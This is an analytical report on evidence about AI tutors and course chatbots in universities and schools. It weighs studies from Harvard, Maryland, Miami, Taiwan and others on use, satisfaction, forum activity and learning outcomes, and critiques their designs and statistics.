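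Novelty can raise early ratings. *The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students* (2024) lists fading novelty and tighter limits on free ChatGPT accounts as possible reasons why fewer students were using AI daily or hourly than before. At Arizona State, the share of participants using the tutor fell from 90% in the second module to 59% in the ninth. The novelty may have worn off, but the material had also become harder, and students said the tutor was less useful for it. In CS50, prompts per user rose during 2023, so interest in the Duck had not faded by the end of its first term.

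Satisfaction can also stay high while students grow less sure that they are learning. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) followed students in data science courses who were using LLMs in general. They rated the benefit on a scale from −1 (help only with finishing the task) to +2 (a deeper understanding). The average fell from 0.67 in the third week to 0.47 at the end of term, while satisfaction remained high. Students were divided on whether they would have learned more without AI. The sample was small, but the study measured satisfaction separately from perceived learning, which a question like "Was it helpful?" does not do.

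Students often cannot check the answers they are rating, and this is the hardest problem to fix. KAIST asked the 128 students who had sent at least five questions whether they had had any problems. The most common complaint was slow replies, with 22 reports, while only ten students mentioned incorrect answers. Together these students had asked 3,630 questions. If 2% of the replies were wrong, which is about the lowest rate anyone has measured in a course, around 40 of the 128 would have received at least one wrong answer. Most of those students would then have either not noticed the error or not thought it worth reporting.

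Good references can give students a sound reason to trust an assistant. Hungarian students told Szabó and colleagues that they relied on the assistant because it pointed to specific readings and page numbers, and that they "wouldn't believe it if it were just ChatGPT". CS50's 69%, by contrast, measures how confident students felt, and there is no indication of how many had checked.

### Miami University's accounting course

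In autumn 2026, students in every section of an introductory managerial accounting course at Miami University in Ohio complained to the business school about the use of AI in class and on assignments. The Miami Student's *Miami University professor alters course after backlash about AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the professor, Matt Cobabe, had built a detailed chatbot that simulated a fictional company's data. He wanted it to do the data analysis so that students could concentrate on the accounting.

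One student said the chatbot was meant to help set up each problem, but students could get it to do the whole assignment. He got perfect scores and "didn't learn anything". Cobabe's explanation was that the chatbot was too complex for an introductory class, and he reported that his colleagues called it an "interesting idea, wrong level". The two accounts are consistent, since a beginner who can't follow what a tool is doing is likely to copy its output.

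Cobabe worked with his department to rebuild the course around packets of exercises. The same student called the change "day and night" and said he felt more engaged "because it feels like he's engaged." The article quotes only two students and gives no count of those who complained, so it is unclear how widespread the anger was. But these students already knew AI well. The Miami Student's *An unexpected contributor* (2026) reports a survey by Miami professors in which 92% of student respondents had used generative AI and 88% had used it for academic work.

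Cobabe kept a second chatbot, "Explain it Back", which asks follow-up questions as the student talks it through a problem. Another student called it "one of the things that was actually effective." The students quoted disliked a chatbot that did their thinking for them and welcomed one that made them think. A helpfulness rating could easily have missed this, because students might also rate a chatbot that gets them full marks as very helpful. The first chatbot was also built into the coursework, so a Miami student who disliked the simulation still had to hand in the assignment, whereas a student who dislikes the Duck can ignore it.

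### Fewer questions for staff

CS50's students asked an average of 0.89 questions each on the course forum in autumn 2022, and 0.28 in autumn 2023, when the Duck was fully available. Malan and colleagues add that students attended 51% of available office hours without AI and 30% with it.

The Duck probably caused some of this drop, but forum participation was falling in other courses too. *When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell* (Zahn, Hridi and colleagues, 2026) compared two programming courses at North Carolina State University before and after autumn 2023. Contributions per student fell by 55% in the first course, which prohibited generative AI until it introduced an internal AI tool in autumn 2024, though its forum was already quiet before then. They fell by 17% in the second, which prohibited generative AI until spring 2025. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) covers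 another large programming course, which did not permit LLMs until autumn 2025. Posts per student fell from 2.0 in autumn 2023 to 0.7 in spring 2025, and office-hours visits per student roughly halved between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

Activity on CS50's forum was already low by autumn 2023, while forum activity in two of the other three courses had not yet begun to fall. This suggests that the Duck drew questions away sooner than ChatGPT alone would have. The evidence is weak, because CS50's averages combine campus and online students, and a change in that mix could also have changed the averages.

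Fewer questions can be a relief for staff. If the averages hold for CS50's 500 campus students, the forum received about 300 fewer questions in a term, which would have taken staff 25 hours to answer at five minutes each. The Harvard team hoped that instant explanations of code would free office hours for harder conversations about design, but it has not reported whether those conversations changed.

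Daily Trojan (2026) reports that Sanjay Madhav, who teaches programming at the University of Southern California, used to see 10 to 15 students at his weekly office hours and now sees one or two at most. He still sets aside four hours a week, so he has gained no time, and he finds it harder to get to know his students. He blames ChatGPT, not a course assistant, but a course assistant that kept students away from office hours would have the same effect.

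Students also lose contact with one another. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues, 2025) found that students often answered a classmate's question by sending them to AI. In Colorado, hardly anyone used the button for sharing a conversation.

A drop in forum posts can be good or bad, depending on which students stop posting. In the more advanced of the North Carolina courses, forum activity had no clear link with grades before generative AI spread, but afterwards students with low grades posted significantly less than those with high grades. The students with low grades may have been getting good help from a chatbot, or they may have been falling behind without staff noticing. An assistant's logs could help staff find out which, but only if the course can identify the student. Trinity's lecturers could not follow up with struggling students because students used the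 assistant anonymously.

In autumn 2025, when the course in *DURA* began to permit LLMs, office-hours visits rose from 2.4 to 3.1 per student, so contact with staff does not always fall when students can use LLMs. The course also introduced retakes that term, which gave students another reason to come and discuss their mistakes.

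## Do courses with an assistant get better results?

To find out whether an assistant helps students learn more, a university has to compare students who had one with similar students who did not. High ratings and quieter office hours don't show this. CS50 can't make the comparison because its whole campus class got the Duck at once. The University of Maryland made it and found lower grades in sections with an assistant, but so few students used the assistant that their use probably did not cause most of the drop. AI tutors have done better in trials where students worked through a planned lesson or a set of problems.

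### The Maryland trial

Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) reports that Maryland asked one of its own education researchers, Jing Liu, to test its Virtual Study Assistant before releasing it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course pages, while the other 15 taught without it. The study included 2,379 undergraduates in courses ranging from English and maths to biology and the social sciences.

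The team grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses into blocks, then randomised within each block. This let them compare a biology section that had the assistant with another biology section rather than an English class. Some of the results use only blocks in which every instructor taught the same course, which is the fairest comparison but includes fewer instructors.

Instructors in the assistant group received setup directions, videos, suggested talking points and a weekly email with usage statistics. Their students received links to a guide, but nobody had to use the assistant. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to an assistant, whether or not students opened it.

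Liu and colleagues at Maryland compared sections of the same course and found that access to an assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how widely results are spread, which allows comparisons between courses that mark differently. A loss of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. In the full sample, the loss was 0.29 SD, with a P value below 0.10. The P value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the assistant made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

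Students with access also did less on the course website. In sections of the same course, page views fell by 0.37 SD, active days by 0.51 SD and recorded participation by 0.90 SD. Fewer page views could be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for a deadline doesn't need to open the syllabus. The drop in participation is more worrying because participation covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. It may also have lowered grades directly, if students lost marks for missing work.

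Homework scores did not improve either, and some estimates were negative. Liu and colleagues cite earlier trials in which general chatbots improved the work students did with AI, so they had reason to expect a gain on homework. The students in those trials sometimes did worse afterwards without AI.

Estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students (those whose parents did not go to college) as for their classmates, which could matter a great deal for a public university. But the team found little evidence of differences between other groups, and any doubt about the overall loss also applies to this comparison.

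### What students asked it

Of the requests, 73.8% sought information, an explanation or a solution, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools, gives the total as 3,460 requests, so only about 24 in the whole term asked for feedback.

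Arizona State's cybersecurity students, unlike Maryland's, used about a third of their messages to check or fix their own work. Their course was mostly hands-on challenges, so they usually had an attempt to show the assistant. Maryland's mix of messages may therefore reflect the assignments as much as the students' attitude to learning.

The assistant's settings did little to encourage students to make their own attempts. It gave direct answers unless an instructor switched on a tutor mode, which guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors ended the term with that mode on.

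### If only users were affected

Palmer reported that about 15% of the students with access used the assistant at least once. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor who uses AI in his own teaching, centred his critique on this figure in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). He also cites the paper's findings that about 40% of users had only one session, that one or two science and technology courses accounted for most of the use, and that use rose around exam dates.

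If access affected only the students who used the assistant, the average loss in the class divided by the share of users gives the loss per user:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A student in the middle of the class would fall below about 99% of it. The same division gives a loss of 6 SD per user for participation. A chatbot that many users opened once before an exam can't plausibly have caused losses this large.

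So most of the gap must come from students who never used the assistant. Even if each user had lost 1 SD, the other 85% would have had to lose an average of 0.26 SD for the class average to fall by 0.37 SD. The University of Maryland confirms on its page about the trial that the findings held for students who had access but did not use the tool.

Bartanen concludes that the results are hard to believe on their face, because with so little use he would have expected no measurable effect. He praises the random assignment as rare and ambitious, but considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong. He also objects to the word "tutoring" for a tool that mostly answered one-off questions.

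Low use also made it harder for the trial to detect a benefit from the assistant. If the assistant had raised each user's grade by 0.3 SD, a large benefit, the class average would have risen by only 0.045 SD. A trial with 30 instructors could not have detected a rise that small.

### What else could have lowered the grades

Access to the assistant could have harmed students who never used it only by changing something else about the course. In a passage that Bartanen quotes, Liu and colleagues ask readers to consider the "broader AI environment in the university and society". Students who see an official chatbot on the course page might conclude that AI is acceptable for coursework and turn to ChatGPT. L O L G O P accepts such an explanation and presents the nonusers' lower grades as further evidence of harm, whereas Bartanen treats the low use of the assistant as a reason for doubt.

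The explanation is possible, but students in the other sections had ChatGPT too. A link that most students ignored would therefore have had to increase the class's use of other tools enough to lower the whole class's grades. Surveying both groups about their ChatGPT use could test this.

Instructors may also have changed how they taught. If they expected the assistant to answer routine questions, they might have held fewer online discussions or set fewer quizzes, which would have lowered recorded participation for everyone. This fits the nonusers' results better than any direct effect of the chatbot. In the team's survey, users were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their instructor fewer questions. This is consistent with the drop in forum and office-hours questions at CS50, but too few students used the assistant for it to explain the gap.

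Differences in grading could produce the same pattern without any change in learning. Two instructors teaching the same course can differ in how strictly they mark, how they treat late work and how much they count participation. The instructors also knew whether their section had the assistant, and some may have marked more harshly because they suspected students of using AI. A common exam, marked by someone else who did not know which section each student was in, would rule this out.

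Chance is a serious possibility because the team randomised instructors, not students. Students in a section share an instructor, so the 2,379 students provide far less information than if they had been randomised individually. With individual randomisation into two equal groups, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, would have been about 0.04 SD. A loss of 0.29 SD with a P value between 0.05 and 0.10 implies a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.18 SD. The 95% interval would then run from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly no effect.

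Random assignment makes the two groups of instructors alike on average, but any one draw of 15 can contain more strict markers than the other group. The same-course sample removes differences between subjects, but it has fewer instructors, so differences in how strictly they mark are less likely to even out. Grades from the same instructors' earlier terms would help show whether the groups already differed.

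A conference abstract by Maryland staff, *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), describes the study as covering more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students, but the paper reports 30 instructors and 2,379 students. The abstract may count everyone the team recruited. But if instructors left after learning which group they were in, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

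Differences between instructors, in teaching, grading or both, seem the most likely of these explanations because they would affect users and nonusers alike. The trial provides better evidence on the narrower question of whether adding an optional chatbot to a course page raises grades across a class. It did not raise them, and the estimates make a large improvement unlikely.

### The authors' answers and the university's decision

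The paper concedes several of Bartanen's points. It limits its findings to the assistant "as configured and introduced in this study" and says that the trial does not establish what a more guided tutor would do.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) have also revised their wording. In the 30 September version of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, they wrote that an AI tutor "may displace" engagement. The later version has "may reduce", adds the word "access" to the title, and gives the weaker full-sample result in the abstract. These changes make the claims more accurate, but the abstract still leaves out the 15%, which readers need to interpret the 0.37.

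Liu told Barshay that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". He had wanted the Maryland paper released alongside a more hopeful study of maths practice in Arizona schools. Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost and a co-author of the paper, described the result more cautiously than the abstract did. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she told Palmer.

The university kept the campus-wide release on hold and wrote new guidance for instructors. It said the findings do not mean that AI tutors are inherently harmful, but that access "is not, by itself, an instructional intervention." This is a sensible reading of a trial in which 85% of students never opened the assistant. Delaying the release was also reasonable, since the university had no evidence of a benefit and could not rule out a loss.

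### Harvard's physics lessons

A trial in a Harvard physics course had a much more favourable result. Its tutor, PS2 Pal, taught a planned lesson. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin, who teaches the course, and his colleagues instructed it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time and never give the full solution in one message. It also had to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer.

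The study compared the AI lesson with an active learning class, in which students work on problems with classmates while the instructor gives feedback. This is a more demanding comparison than a lecture. Half the students had the AI lesson one week and the class the next, and the other half did the reverse. This made it possible to compare each student's results under both methods, which removes differences in ability that could distort a comparison between two separate groups.

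Students scored higher after the AI lessons, with a median test score of 4.5 compared with 3.5 after the class. Kestin's team put the advantage at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. The typical student also spent less time on the AI lesson, 49 minutes compared with about 60 in class. The team published its data, and a re-analysis, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, describes the week-by-week swap as a solid design.

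However, the trial lasted only two weeks, and students took the test soon after each lesson. The trial therefore does not show what they remembered by the final exam, or whether the tutor would work as well for a whole term, once the novelty had worn off.

### A Python course that chose the next problem

The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) covers a longer trial, in which close to 800 high-school students in Taiwan took a five-month online Python course after school. The paper on the trial is *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Angel Chung of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues.

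Every student had the same AI tutor, which was not supposed to give away answers. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on the student's answers, code revisions and conversations with the tutor. These problems were meant to be challenging but not overwhelming.

The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam, taken in person without devices, according to AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*. This would move an average student to about the 56th percentile. Some accounts equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, which is a surprising amount for a five-month after-school course, and Chung called her conversion "not a perfect estimate".

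The exam strengthens the trial because students could not get a good mark by copying from a chatbot. But both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial does not show whether having one is better than having none. The personalised group practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the other group. The algorithm seems to have helped mainly by keeping students practising, and beginners gained the most.

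### One hour of tutoring for a graduate admissions test

In summer 2026, StudentBench compared AI tutors with human ones on the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Northcutt and colleagues gave 2,383 participants a 27-question test, an hour of tutoring and a second test with new questions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor on a live video call, or a control group that watched unrelated videos instead. Both kinds of tutor could see the student's mistakes on the first test, but not the questions on the second.

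Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), which is between one and a half and two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with human tutors (90% interval 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more).

The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if that whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, and it did. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the benefit over watching videos. The interval is more reassuring, because even at its lower end AI tutoring would lose about a third of that benefit. The results on the verbal questions alone were too uncertain to establish equivalence.

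The comparison with humans is also less reliable than one would expect with 2,383 participants. The equivalence test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind its estimate of uncertainty, probably because a few human tutors taught a large share of the sessions. The result would then depend on how good those tutors were. Maryland had a similar problem with its 30 instructors.

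Northcutt and colleagues also found that one AI tutor matched human tutoring at about 1/918 of the cost per point gained. They tested each AI tutor separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the result for this one was only narrowly significant (P = 0.044). The evidence that AI tutoring beats no tutoring, averaged over 13 tutors, is much stronger.

| Source | Students | What the AI group had | Comparison | Result for the AI group |
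|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Access to an optional assistant | Sections without it | Grades 0.37 SD lower in the same courses, 0.29 SD in all |
| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | Harvard physics students | Planned AI lesson | Active learning in class | Median test score of 4.5, compared with 3.5 |
| The Hechinger Report, on Chung's trial | Nearly 800 high-school students | AI tutor and personalised problems | Same tutor, fixed problems | 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam |
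| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 participants | One hour with an AI tutor | Unrelated videos | 6.15 percentage points more improvement |

### How a lesson differs from a bot that waits for questions

These results are consistent with Maryland's because the students did different things. Suppose a physics student believes that a ball thrown straight up has no acceleration at its highest point, when in fact gravity is still accelerating it downward. An optional assistant could explain this well, but the student has no reason to ask. As Chung told the Hechinger Report, "Students usually don't know what they don't know." In a lesson, the tutor can ask for the acceleration at the top and work on the mistake when the student answers "zero."

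A lesson also gets students to attempt problems themselves. PS2 Pal prompted them to try each step, and the Python course gave them a series of problems. At Maryland, a student could ask for an explanation, read it and stop without finding out whether they could solve the next problem alone. Students can avoid that test even more easily when an assistant gives away solutions.

Planned lessons also prevent low use, at least during a trial. StudentBench's participants spent an hour in their assigned condition, and the researchers excluded incomplete and low-effort sessions. Students with an optional assistant can ignore it all term, and those who use it may already be struggling. At Maryland, students with weaker high-school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, although not all the differences were statistically significant. Comparing users' grades with nonusers' could therefore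 make an assistant look less effective than it is.

Results also depend on what the assistant is compared with. StudentBench's control group spent the hour learning nothing about the GRE, so a decent textbook might also have beaten it. Harvard's tutor was compared with a good class, which is a harder test. An optional assistant in an ordinary course has to add something to what students already get from the textbook, the instructor, classmates and ChatGPT.

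Even an assistant inside a structured course may go largely unused. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The practice problems probably produced most of the gain in scores.

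In the maths experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly. This rule alone did not improve scores on a later test. The results were most encouraging when the rule was combined with an AI tutor, so that students who made a mistake got help and then tried again. The gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised, but they are evidence about delayed learning, which the Harvard trial and StudentBench did not measure.

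Teachers also assigned the problems in the Arizona study, which Liu released alongside the Maryland one. Half of its 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor called Goblins, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on a state-style year-end test than similar students who used it less. Barshay rightly warns that more motivated students may have both practised more and scored higher. The study is stronger evidence that teachers can get students to use a tool than that the tool raises scores.

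Adding structure to students' AI use does not guarantee better results. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an economics instructor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compares two sections of the same course, which he taught one after the other on the same days. He allowed AI in only one section, where students received training and had to disclose their use. That section did no better on proctored exams or final grades, although its students felt more efficient and confident. The exams were on paper, without notes or devices, but UMass Amherst notes that the sample was small. The students also used general AI tools, so the training changed how they used AI but did not give them a planned sequence of lessons.

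The trial most similar to Maryland's, conducted across 19 universities by Li, Bray and colleagues, found that AI tools improved learning. Instructors in that trial designed the tools around their classes' needs, whereas most of Maryland's instructors left the assistant on its default setting.
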